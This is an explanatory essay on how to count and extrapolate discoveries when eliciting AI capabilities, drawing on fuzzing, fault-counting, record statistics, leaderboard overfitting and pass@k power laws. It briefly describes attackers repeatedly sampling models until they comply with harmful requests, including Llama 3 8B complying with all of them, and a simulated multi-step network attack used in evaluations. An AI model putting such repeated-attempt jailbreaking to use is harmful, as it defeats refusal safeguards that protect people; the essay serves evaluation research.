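The researchers' tool takes one crash and reduces the program to the smallest version that still crashes in the same way. It then runs the other crashing inputs on this reduced program and groups those that crash it with the original. This produced 17 groups, with two more listed separately, and classified 99.1 per cent of the crashes correctly. The method works better than coverage profiles and stack hashes because it tests whether crashes have the same cause, while they compare only the routes by which the program reached the crash.

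### Firmware in 2026

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) reports that duplicate rules still both split and merge bugs in firmware, the software built into devices such as door locks and drones. A bug can be split because hardware can interrupt firmware at any moment. If an interrupt arrives slightly later, the program may be in a different function when it crashes, and the same bug leaves a different call stack. In one program, two separate memory errors can damage the same variable and cause a crash in the same place, so a rule that goes by crash location counts them as one bug.

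Many firmware researchers sort crashes by hand for this reason, but hand sorting can also miss bugs. The developers of one fuzzer reported two bugs in the software of a radio-controlled door lock. Duong and colleagues found a third. They believe the developers missed it because one easily triggered bug had produced about 1,600 crashes. Evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same software also missed it.

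Some researchers measure how much of a program's code the fuzzer executes instead of counting bugs. Like a benchmark score, this measure is graded, and it can rise for the wrong reason. In a thermostat's firmware, a bug let the fuzzer jump to code it could not otherwise have reached. When Duong and colleagues fixed the bug and repeated the test, more than 35 per cent of the original coverage disappeared.

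They propose writing a separate test, called a bug oracle, for each known bug. In one program, for example, a user can send a device commands meant for another type of device. The oracle checks whether the device is of the right type just before the program carries out such a command. Oracles can detect a bug even when it does not cause a crash. The team wrote 313 of them for 61 programs. Diagnosing a bug took between half an hour and four hours, and writing its oracle took about another half hour.

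A set of oracles is complete when every crash matches one of them. If a crash matches none, somebody has to diagnose it and write a new oracle. Oracles are therefore good for comparing fuzzers on bugs people already understand, but they cannot show how many bugs remain undiscovered.

### Counts that two people can agree on

Even a careful diagnosis requires some judgement. Klees and colleagues decided that one large update to cxxfilt contained five separate repairs, but they concede that another observer might have divided the changes differently.

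Munson and Nikora (2002), in *Toward A Quantifiable Definition of Software Faults*, complained that under the most widely used definitions, two people with the same failure reports may count different numbers of faults, which adds noise to any model that uses the counts. Not every disagreement would spoil an estimate of the share of faults remaining. If one person always counts twice as many faults as another, both get the same share. But the estimate can go wrong if one takes over from the other halfway through testing, or if one person's standards change along the way.

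A more exact definition of a fault does not necessarily produce a count. In *What is a fault?*, Ghardallou, Desharnais and colleagues (2017) call one program more correct than another if it correctly handles every input that the other does, and at least one more. They define a fault as any part of a program that somebody could replace to make the program more correct.

One of their examples is a program that counts the letters, digits and symbols in a text. It has two wrong statements: one adds two instead of one for every capital letter, and the other fails to recognise Z as a capital. Correcting the first makes the program right for any text without a capital Z. Correcting only the second does not help, because the program would still count every capital twice. On their definition, the treatment of Z is apparently not a fault by itself until the double counting is corrected, although the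 two statements together do form a fault. The number of faults in the program therefore depends on which repairs have already been made and on whether statements are counted singly or in combination.

Elicitation has the same difficulty when a scaffold is useless until the model has a command line. *Quantifying Faultiness (2021)* reports a related experiment that planted eight errors in a small benchmark program. It argues that it is wrong to say the program has eight faults, or to measure how faulty any program is by counting faults.

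Munson and Nikora wanted a fault count that anyone could reproduce, so at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory they developed a standard for reading faults directly from the records of changes to the code. *The effects of fault counting methods on fault model quality* (Nikora and Munson, 2004) compared this standard with two existing ways of counting and found that it produced better models. The models used measurements of how much the code had changed to predict how many faults programmers would introduce, rather than fitting growth curves.

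The rule that Munson and Nikora published with a third author in 2006 counts the tokens that change each time a programmer submits new code. A token is the smallest meaningful unit of a program, such as a name, a number or an operator. *Paper*, a 2009 blog post by jonpipitone, calls this solution "bold, simple, and ludicrous", on the grounds that it replaces the inherently messy notion of a fault with a count of changed tokens.

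The post does not argue the point further, but the shop's delivery rule shows the difficulty with counting each changed token as a fault. Replacing "more than 100" with "100 or more" might change one token and so count as one fault. Rewriting the whole rule in a dozen new tokens would count as a dozen faults, although both repairs have the same effect for customers. The improvement in model quality is also weaker evidence than it seems. If faults are measured in changed tokens, both sides of the model measure how much code has changed, which may explain some of the better fit.

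The token count could still be used to estimate the share of faults remaining if repairs stayed about the same size throughout testing. If faults found late need larger repairs, the estimate would be too high.

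## Counting each new best score

Under this rule, researchers count one event whenever a run scores higher than every run before it. They need only a log of scores in the order the runs took place. They don't have to record which tasks each run solved or decide whether two techniques belong to the same family. Two people reading the same log will get the same count, and outsiders can apply the rule to a published leaderboard.

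The drawback is that new best scores also occur when elicitation achieves nothing. Statisticians call a new best a record and have worked out how often records occur in that case.

### New bests that arise by chance

Suppose that researchers try ten configurations that are all equally good, so that their scores differ only by luck. In mathematical terms, the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The first run is a new best by definition, and the second beats it half the time. The tenth run is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth, so it has one chance in ten of being the best so far. In general, run n is a new best with probability 1/n, and the expected number of new bests in n runs is

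1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. *Limit theorems for record indicators in threshold F^α-schemes* (2019) calls the result the Dwass–Rényi theorem, and the usual reference is Rényi (1962), *Théorie des éléments saillants d'une suite d'observations*. Under the theorem, new bests are also independent of one another, so a new best on run 7 does not change the chance of another on run 8.

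Glick (1978), in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, checked the formula against 65 years of rain and snow in Vancouver. For each month of the year, Glick counted the record highs and lows, reading the years forwards and then backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77, and the formula gives 4.76. People Glick asked usually guessed a higher number, and their guesses for longer series were much too high.

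| Runs | Expected new bests |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 |
| 20 | 3.60 |
| 40 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 |

For 20 runs, the expected number of new bests is therefore 2.93 in the first ten and 0.67 in the last ten. From these, the two-halves formula estimates a total of about 3.8, with 0.2 still to come. But the next 20 runs should bring another 0.68 on average, and the expected total grows without limit with more runs. More data makes the estimate worse, because with 100 runs in each half the formula estimates that only 0.1 new bests remain.

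The fit fails because the Goel-Okumoto curve levels off, while the sum grows without limit. The sum is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577, so it is almost identical to Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic curve with θ = 1 and λ₀ = 1.78, which matches every row of the table to within 0.01. A record of new best scores produced by chance alone therefore resembles the test record of a program with an unlimited number of faults.

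Long stretches without a new best are also normal. Glick shows that doubling any number of runs brings no new best exactly half the time, so a team that doubles its runs and finds nothing better has learned little about whether better scores are possible. The median wait for the next new best also grows quickly, from 26 runs after the fourth to 69 after the fifth and 183 after the sixth.

The count depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show how high they might go. Suppose five runs score 41, 44, 43, 47 and 46. The first, second and fourth are new bests, and the same three runs would be new bests if the scores were 41, 60, 50, 90 and 80. A model stuck just below 48 and a model that can reach 90 can therefore produce identical logs of new bests.

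The sizes of the gains depend on how the scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly up to a ceiling, each new best halves the remaining distance to it on average, so the gains shrink. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews the other cases. The average gain stays constant if the distribution has an exponential tail, in which very high scores become rarer at a steady rate. It shrinks if the tail is thinner and grows if the tail is thicker.

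### When researchers search instead of sampling

The theorem assumes that each run is drawn from the same distribution, but elicitation researchers keep what worked and build on it. If they succeed, later runs come from a better distribution than earlier ones. Glick describes a similar contrast found by the statisticians Foster and Stuart. British athletes broke records at their annual championships far more often than Oxford's rainfall did, because training had improved over the decades.

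Unusually many new bests are therefore evidence of real improvement. If all 21 configurations in the invented record, counting the baseline, had been equally good, luck would have produced 2.6 new bests after the baseline on average. The record has nine, and equally good configurations would produce that many in only about one in 4,400 such records. This rules out luck as the whole explanation, but does not show which of the nine gains were real or how far the improvement could go.

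Scores can be improving even when the count of new bests is small. Wergen reviews the linear drift model, in which the average score rises by the same amount with every run and individual scores vary randomly around that average. For one bell-shaped distribution with a longer upper tail, the model gives an exact probability of a new best on each run. If the average rises by 0.4 points per run and the standard deviation is about 5 points, the first ten runs produce 3.3 new bests on average and the next ten produce 1.2. With no improvement, the figures are 2.9 and 0.7. Over the twenty runs, an 8-point rise in the average score adds only about one new best to the count.

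From 3.3 and 1.2, the two-halves formula estimates a total of 5.3 new bests, with 0.7 still to come. But the chance of a new best settles at about 9.5 per cent per run and stays there while progress continues. Over a long series, the two halves would contain almost equal numbers of new bests, and the estimated total would become very large.

Rising effort can produce a similar pattern with no progress. Suppose that researchers report the best score from each round, and every attempt has the same distribution of scores. The chance that a round brings a new best is then its share of all the attempts so far. If the first four rounds contain one, one, two and four attempts, and the number keeps doubling, every round after the first has a 50 per cent chance. Wergen mentions a 1975 model of sports records in which the number of athletes grows exponentially, so records keep falling at a constant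 rate even though no individual athlete improves. A plot of new bests has to show attempts on the horizontal axis, because a count per round would make growing effort look like steady discovery.

Benchmark scores also tie, because a benchmark of 60 tasks allows only 61 scores. Suppose a model's score is equally likely to take any of ten values. The third-highest value becomes a new best only if it turns up before the two above it, which has a probability of 1/3. Adding up these probabilities for all ten values gives an average of at most 2.93 new bests, however many runs the researchers make. If they also count runs that equal the best score, the count keeps growing by about one for every ten runs.

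Wergen and colleagues found that rounding temperatures to whole degrees Fahrenheit at American weather stations changed the number of heat records enough that it could have hidden an effect of global warming.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Luck also inflates the best score. If a configuration has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 100 independent benchmark tasks, its score on a single run has a standard error of 5 points. If researchers run it ten times and report the best run, the reported score will on average be about 7.7 points too high. The average inflation rises to about 9.3 points for the best of 20 runs and 12.5 points for the best of 100.

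The same thing happens if the ten runs use ten different prompts that make no difference. The log might begin at 50, pass through one or two new bests and end at 58. The best-scoring prompt would appear to add eight points even though it has no effect.

These figures assume that the model has a 50% chance of solving each task, which makes the noise as large as possible. If the model always solved the same 50 tasks and always failed the rest, its score would never change from run to run. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the cases in between with ρ, the correlation between two attempts at the same task. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if the model always or never solves each task. The run-to-run standard error in this example is 5 × √(1 − ρ) points. At ρ = 0.5 it is 3.5 points, and the best of ten runs is on average 5.4 points too high.

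### Re-runs and held-out tasks

Researchers can remove most of this error by rerunning the winning configuration and discarding the score that made it the winner. The average of ten fresh runs of the coin-toss configuration has a standard error of 1.6 points and no upward bias. Including the winning run would make the average about 0.7 points too high.

Re-running configurations makes false gains smaller but not less frequent. Suppose researchers run each of ten equally good configurations ten times and compare the averages. The best average is only 2.4 points too high, but the averages are independent draws from one distribution, so the expected number of new bests is still 2.93.

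Re-runs also use the same tasks, so a configuration that happens to suit these 100 tasks will suit them again on every re-run. Bay and Yearick show that, for estimating how well the model would do on tasks of that kind in general, m attempts at a task are worth only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than two.

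To detect this kind of luck, researchers can choose the configuration on one set of tasks and score it on another. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this. Its Photo Quality Prediction contest used 3,600 test items for a public leaderboard that competitors could see throughout, and another 8,400 for a private leaderboard that decided the final ranking. This works less well on small benchmarks, because setting aside half of 100 tasks raises the standard error of a run on the other half to 7.1 points. Held-out tasks also no longer provide an independent check once researchers use them to decide what to try next, so they can confirm a final score but not each of a long series of new bests.

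*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a "boosting attack" that shows how much feedback can distort leaderboard scores. In a contest where each answer is yes or no, a competitor submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent on the leaderboard, and then submits the majority answer for each item. The lists kept are, on average, slightly better than chance on the items that the leaderboard uses, and the majority vote adds these small advantages together.

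With 4,000 leaderboard items and 400 random lists, the combined list would score about 57 per cent by a rough calculation, while the best single list would score only about 52. On new items the combined list scores 50 per cent, because its answers are random guesses. Elicitation researchers do not submit lists of answers, so they cannot exploit the scores as directly, but a researcher who keeps every wording change that happened to help on the same tasks accumulates chance gains in much the same way.

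### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, ignores small improvements. It compares each submission's score with the best score on display. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps showing the old one, and the competitor learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than η.

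The proof that this works rests on how little a competitor can learn:

1. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each accepted improvement is larger than about η, so the displayed score can change only about 1/η times. A step of 0.05 allows about 20 changes.
2. A short list of when the changes came and what the new scores were therefore describes everything that the competitor has seen.
3. There are few such lists, so the feedback can lead the competitor to only a limited number of different submissions.
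4. With enough test items, it is unlikely that the leaderboard is badly wrong about any of them.

A larger step leaves fewer possible histories but hides more real progress. The step that balances these effects is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of test items, and it gives a worst-case error on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n items. Under Kaggle's own method, the error can grow with the square root of k.

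This guarantee is of little use to a benchmark of 100 tasks. The cube-root rule suggests a step of about 20 points, and the logarithm makes it larger. The requirement rises again when several teams work on the same tasks. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and halving the permitted error multiplies the number needed by about eight.

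Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the required step from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best task by task, and requires the gain to exceed one standard error of the difference. Suppose that on 100 tasks a new configuration solves 13 that the old one missed and misses 7 that the old one solved. The gain is 6 points and the required step is 4.5, so the gain counts. If those numbers are 23 and 17 instead, the gain is still 6 points but the required step is 6.3, so the gain does not count.

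Blum and Hardt call their use of this test "primarily heuristic". It corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15 and does not adjust for the number of submissions. For the coin-toss configuration, the step would be about 7 points, and in a series of 20 identical runs, the chance that at least one run after the first passed it would still be roughly two in three. This is far fewer false gains than the 2.6 that the plain rule would count on average.

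They tested this version in two experiments. Under the boosting attack, Kaggle's method gave a score that was strongly biased upward, while the Ladder's error was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random lists. In the second experiment, they replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to the Photo Quality contest. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, with a few places swapped in the top ten. The Ladder did little harm there, but the replay could not show much benefit because competitors had hardly overfitted.

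### What a larger step does to the curve

A minimum step can limit the number of events regardless of the model. On a 60-task benchmark with 10 tasks solved at baseline, a four-task step allows at most 12 events, because only 50 tasks remain.

Wergen's results show that the effect of a step depends on the tail of the score distribution. If the tail is exponential, a step lowers the chance of every later new best by the same proportion, so the estimated share remaining does not change, as with Tandem's reports and defects. If the tail is thicker, gains eventually become so large that the step hardly matters. If it is thinner, as with normally distributed noise, typical gains eventually fall below the step and the count flattens early.

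The flattening is easy to calculate when scores have a firm upper limit. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 40 and 60 points. Without a minimum step, the expected number of new bests grows without limit as runs are added. If researchers count only runs that beat the previous best by more than one point, the expected number never passes 3.05, and with a four-point step it never passes 1.81. The Goel-Okumoto curve would fit these counts better than it fits the plain count, but only because the rule ignores small gains.

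Researchers also have to decide whether to measure the step from the previous best score or from the last score counted. Gouet, López and Sanz (2007), in *Asymptotic normality for the counting process of weak records and δ-records*, define a δ-record as a value that exceeds the previous maximum by more than δ, and mention a variant that measures from the last value counted. The Ladder and the four-point rule for the invented record both use the variant, so small gains can add up until they pass the step. If the step were measured from the previous best, only the gains at rounds 1, 4 and 12 would count, and the estimated share remaining would be 25 per cent instead of 11.

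The size of the step matters as much. The next table shows the results of the two-halves formula on the invented record for different step sizes, with each step measured from the last score counted.

| Minimum step (tasks) | Events in rounds 1–10 | Events in rounds 11–20 | Estimated remaining | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 44% |
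| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | no estimate | no estimate |

The share remaining rises and falls as the step grows, so a researcher who tried several steps could get almost any answer. To prevent this, researchers should choose the step based on the noise, before they look at the log. If every task were about equally uncertain, the difference between two runs of the same configuration would have a standard error of about five tasks on this benchmark. A step of five leaves only three events in 20 rounds.

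## Counting each newly solved task

Under this rule, researchers count one event whenever a run solves a task that no earlier run has solved. Of the five candidates, this comes closest to a tester's count of faults. Tasks are discrete, so each discovery adds exactly one to the count. The benchmark also lists each task separately, so researchers can tell when a second run solves a task they have already counted. Fuzzing researchers, by contrast, need stack hashes or a history of repairs to recognize duplicate crashes.

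The rule also sets a known upper limit on the number of events, which software testers never have. Wood had to estimate how many defects Tandem's software contained, while a benchmark of 60 tasks allows at most 60 events. Researchers still don't know how many of the 60 the model could ever solve, or how much effort that would take. To estimate either, they need a table of which run solved which task, not just a log of scores.

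A corrected fault stays corrected, but a model may fail a task it solved earlier, and the count records only that it succeeded once.

### A chance of success for each task

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Suppose that the model solves task i with probability p_i on every attempt, and that attempts are independent. This probability plays the part of a fault's fail set: a task with a high p_i turns up early, and one with a tiny p_i may stay hidden for thousands of attempts. Adding up each task's chance of at least one success in k attempts gives the expected number solved:

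m(k) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

If all N tasks have the same probability p, this is the Goel-Okumoto curve again, with a = N and b = −ln(1 − p).

If the probabilities differ, each task still follows an exponential curve, but the sum of the curves is not exponential. The easy tasks are solved first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The discovery rate per remaining task therefore falls with more attempts, whereas it is constant in the Goel-Okumoto model.

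For example, a model might solve 50 tasks in a 100-task benchmark with probability 0.2 per attempt and the other 50 with probability 0.002. After 10 attempts at every task, it will have solved 45.6 on average, nearly all of them from the easier group. After 20 attempts, it will have solved 51.4. From the 45.6 tasks solved in the first 10 attempts and the 5.8 newly solved in the next 10, the two-halves formula estimates a total of 52.2 solvable tasks, which would leave fewer than one still unsolved, when 48.6 actually remain.

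The same fit is less inaccurate over short horizons. It predicts 0.8 new tasks in the next 20 attempts, and the true average is 2.5. The large error is in the total, which is what someone worried about undiscovered capability would want to know.

The curve still predicts poorly when researchers know the size of the benchmark. If they fix a at 100 and choose b so that the curve passes through 51.4 after 20 attempts, it predicts that the model will have solved 99.9 tasks after 200 attempts. The true figure is 66.5. Fitting a leaves the hard tasks out of the total, while fixing it at 100 includes them but treats them as only moderately difficult.

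### When the unsolved share falls as a power of the attempts

Real benchmarks contain tasks with a range of difficulties, not just two groups. In 2024, two research teams reported that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts is roughly ak^(−b), a power law. (These are not Goel and Okumoto's a and b.) When a model has solved most tasks, this negative logarithm is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. At 95 per cent solved, it is 0.051. If b is 0.3, halving the number of unsolved tasks therefore takes about ten times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

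This is puzzling, because the chance of failing on any single task falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) first checked this exponential fall against the 2024 teams' records of small open models working on 128 mathematics problems, and of leading models facing 159 harmful requests that they were supposed to refuse. The failure rate fell exponentially on every problem and request, as the formula predicts.

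The power law comes from the hardest tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of the p_i near zero behaves like p^(b−1). When b = 1, the density is flat near zero. When b is below 1, it rises as p approaches zero, so however many attempts the researchers make, there are always unsolved tasks that further attempts would solve.

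If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Of 100 such tasks, about nine are expected to remain unsolved after 10 attempts, about five after 20, and one after 99. The two-halves formula applied after 20 attempts gives 0.2 tasks remaining, compared with the expected five.

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception in the 2024 data. Attackers got it to comply with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and its curve fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the missing tail of requests with success rates close to zero.

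The theorem is about a smooth distribution and a very large number of attempts, so it can describe only part of any real record. A benchmark has a finite number of tasks, and once the model has solved all but the hardest one, the rest of the curve is that task's exponential. Some tasks may also be impossible for the model. Bay and Yearick show that the solved share then levels off at the share of tasks with p_i above zero. No record of failures can distinguish an impossible task from one that the model would solve once in a million attempts, and the two cases imply different ceilings.

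### Forecasting from a few attempts

Evaluators can usually make between one and a hundred attempts per task, while a popular model may receive the same request thousands of times a day. The common way to estimate success at that scale is to compute the success rate within k attempts, for each k up to the number made, then plot the rates on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent. The points also differ in precision, and a power law usually holds only for values of k larger than those observed. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100 per cent.

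Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of the p_i first and calculating the curve from that. A problem that the model failed in all 100 attempts could have a p_i anywhere from zero to about 0.01, but how much of the distribution lies in that range can be estimated from the number of such problems. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method cut the relative error of the estimated exponent by a factor of about ten, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times less computing for the same accuracy.

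Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later reported that this method consistently underestimated success rates at large k, because the way it binned the observed rates put too much weight near zero. They instead fitted a beta distribution directly to each task's successes and attempts, which did better on tasks from programming contests, school mathematics competitions and a set of harmful requests. They tested three to six models on each set and forecast the results of 10 to 1,000 attempts per task.

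They also changed which tasks get the attempts. Whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 makes no difference to a forecast for 1,000 attempts, since the model will solve the task either way. Their procedure therefore gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. On artificial data, this helped most when there were a few very hard tasks and many easy ones, but they could not isolate its benefit on the real sets.

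Even 10,000 attempts per task, the standard of comparison, could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000. The fitted curve also need not converge on the truth, because a beta distribution may be the wrong shape for a particular benchmark. For instance, it cannot have two separate peaks between 0 and 1, so it would fit the example with two groups of tasks only loosely.

### How the attempts are shared out

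The shape of the curve also depends on the order in which the model attempts tasks. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies in *More Bang for the Buck*. Under solve-to-completion, the model keeps trying one task until it succeeds, then moves to the next. Under their own policy, Reset-and-Discard, the model attempts a task once, then drops the task if it succeeded or puts it at the back of the queue if it failed.

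On the benchmark with two groups, twenty rounds of Reset-and-Discard would solve 51.4 tasks on average. They would take about 1,230 attempts, because solved tasks leave the queue. If the model instead took the tasks in random order and kept trying each one until it solved it, the same number of attempts would solve about six tasks, because it would soon reach one that takes 500 attempts on average.

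Meir and colleagues prove that cycling through the tasks with one attempt each is the best policy for any spread of difficulty, provided that attempts are independent. They also show that if the unsolved share follows a power law with an exponent below 1, which they say is the common case, the number of tasks solved under solve-to-completion grows as the total number of attempts raised to that exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the attempts doubles the number of tasks solved. With Reset-and-Discard and an unlimited supply of tasks, the number solved grows linearly with attempts.

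The same model and tasks can produce a flattening curve or a straight one, depending on how the tasks are scheduled. A reliability growth model fitted to the flattening curve would attribute all of the flattening to a shrinking supply of solvable tasks, even though poor scheduling caused part of it. Effort on the horizontal axis has to mean the same thing throughout, so counting newly solved tasks requires a fixed policy for choosing the next task.

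### Tasks as species

The table of runs and tasks records how often each task has been solved, which the cumulative count leaves out. Ecologists use the same kind of information to estimate how many species live in a forest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing. A test input corresponds to a caught animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a new path through the code or a new crash.

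In Böhme's analogy, an input is like an animal when we count paths, because it follows exactly one path through a program, as an animal belongs to exactly one species. When we count statements or bugs, an input is more like a trap holding several species, because it can run many statements and expose several bugs. A run over a whole benchmark is also like a trap, since it usually solves many tasks, and we record only whether it solved each one.

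Let n be the number of runs, Q₁ the number of tasks solved in exactly one run, and Q₂ the number solved in exactly two.

I. J. Good's 1953 method, which Alan Turing had developed while breaking German codes, estimates the chance of a new discovery. If each observation belongs to one species, the probability that the next one is a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. For runs that solve several tasks, Q₁ is the number of tasks solved in exactly one of the n runs. Dividing Q₁ by the total number of successes in all the runs estimates what share of the next run's successes will be new, and Q₁/n estimates how many new tasks the next run will add.

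The number of tasks still to be found comes from a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

remaining = ((n − 1)/n) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

The formula rests on the idea that nearly all the information about unseen species comes from the rare ones. If all the tasks that the model has solved rarely or never have the same probability p of being solved, the formula is right on average. If their probabilities differ, its estimate is too low, so Böhme treats the result as a lower bound.

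Here are the average results of both methods for the benchmark with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks.

| Attempts at each task | Tasks solved | Actually remaining | Two-halves estimate | Estimate from Q₁ and Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 33.5 | 1.1 | 33.5 |
| 1,000 | 93.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

After 20 attempts, both methods fail. Most of the tasks that the model has solved only once or twice are easy, and they obscure the signal from the hard tasks. After 200 attempts, the model has solved every easy task many times, so the tasks it has solved only once or twice are all hard, and the species estimate is right. The two-halves estimate still fails, because easy tasks dominate the first half however many attempts the model makes.

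From the start, it is much easier to estimate how many new tasks the next attempt will solve than how many are left to discover. After 20 attempts, Q₁ is about 4.8, so Q₁/n is 0.24 new tasks per attempt, against a true average of 0.21.

These are averages, and a single record would be noisier. After 200 attempts, the expected Q₁ is about 13 and the expected Q₂ is only 2.7. If Q₁ is 13, the estimated number of remaining tasks is 42 when Q₂ is 2 and 21 when Q₂ is 4.

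The smallest possible case has two runs, as when Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4. Of the eight problems solved, four were solved in both runs and four in only one, so the formula adds one more problem, for a total of nine. The runs used different scaffolds, so the p_i probably differed between them, and two runs are hardly enough for a firm estimate anyway.

### False ceilings

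Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with ten 100-hour fuzzing runs on each. The estimated number of paths came within 10 per cent of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. But nobody knows how many paths a program really has, and the reference value was the same formula's estimate at 100 hours. The test therefore shows that the estimates stabilize, but not that they are correct.

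The formula's estimates can be too high or too low. In a run on the image library libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, 447 of them once and 70 of them twice. The formula gives about 1,430 paths still to be found, but the fuzzer found only 448 more in the rest of the week. On libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, the average estimate after six hours implied a total of about 8,900 paths, but the runs had found 10,846 after 800 hours.

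The formula assumes that each species keeps the same chance of turning up. A fuzzer such as AFL breaks this assumption because it builds later inputs from the ones that reached new code. On libjpeg-turbo, the curve seemed to level off before the number of paths jumped, so the average estimate was too low for the first 18 hours. Böhme calls such a plateau a false asymptote. One cause is a "magic number", the short code at the start of a file that identifies its type. Until the fuzzer happens to produce the right one, it cannot reach most of the program, and no rare discoveries indicate what remains to be found.

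Elicitation researchers build on their successes in the same way, and a new tool can act as a magic number. Suppose that, after 20 attempts at each task on the two-group benchmark, somebody gives the model a command line, which raises its chance of solving a hard task from 0.002 to 0.1 per attempt. Ten more attempts at each would then solve about 31 of the 48 remaining hard tasks. Neither estimate in the first row of the table would have predicted this increase.

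The probability model extends to this case. If researchers make k₁ attempts with one configuration and k₂ with another, the chance that a task is still unsolved is (1 − p)^k₁(1 − p′)^k₂, where p and p′ are its success rates under the two configurations. But researchers can't know p′ for a configuration that nobody has tried, so an estimate holds only for the configurations in the record. Böhme limits fuzzing results in the same way, to the inputs that a given fuzzer can generate.

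Böhme also argues that the problem shrinks over time in fuzzing, but the reason does not apply to capability elicitation. A fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it finds something new, so its probabilities stop changing as discoveries become rare. Researchers, however, can invent a scaffold at any time, even after a month without a discovery.

### Solved once or solved reliably

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) adds that a statistical guarantee covers only the faults that the checking program can recognise. If a test input lets an intruder gain extra privileges but causes no crash, a checker that looks for memory errors will miss the fault. For tasks, the equivalent of the checking program is the rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and evaluators use several such rules.

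So far "solved" has meant that at least one attempt succeeded. A stricter definition counts a task only if the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts. Under this definition, the number of solved tasks after 20 attempts on the two-group benchmark drops from 51.4 to about 0.1, because hardly any task with a success rate of 0.2 will reach ten successes. Further attempts with the same configuration measure each success rate more precisely but do not add discoveries, so there is no growth curve to fit. The count rises only when a better configuration lifts a task's success rate above one half.

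A third version counts a task as solved only if the model would give the right answer when it had to choose one. Bay and Yearick analyse the common method of returning whichever answer appears most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The right answer has a 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, but the more attempts the model makes, the more likely the wrong answer is to be the most common. The number of tasks solved at least once can therefore rise while the number answered correctly by this method stays flat or even falls.

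Which of these meanings to use depends on who bears the consequences of failed attempts. An intruder who can try a break-in a thousand times unnoticed needs only one success, while a company that wants a model to do its accounts needs most attempts to succeed, and probably nearly all.

### Whole tasks and steps

A model can complete most of a long task and still fail it. In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested new models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. An attempt that completes the first 31 steps adds 31 to a count of steps but nothing to a count of completed tasks.

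Suppose the model has the same chance of completing each step and one failure ends the attempt. At 95 per cent per step, it completes 15 steps on average and the whole attack in 19 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent, it completes 23 steps on average and the whole attack in 52 per cent of attempts. The average number of steps rises by about half, while the rate of complete attacks nearly triples.

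Steps are poor events for a growth model because they come in a fixed order. No attempt can reach step 20 without passing step 19, so one obstacle blocks every later step. If every attempt stops at step 9 until somebody finds a way round, and the next attempt reaches step 25, the log shows 16 new steps from one discovery. Those steps are no more independent than the six points that the invented record gained from a command line. A step count is useful for giving the model partial credit, but it doesn't measure the number of discoveries.

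### A fixed budget or every attempt

Researchers also have to decide whose attempts count, and how much each attempt may cost. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is strict about both. It consists of 68 conjectures from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that people were already using Erdős problems as an informal test of AI, and the new benchmark was meant to add rigour.

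In its official runs, Epoch AI (2026) gives a model one attempt at each problem and limits it to $300 and 72 working hours. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems this way, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3 per cent.

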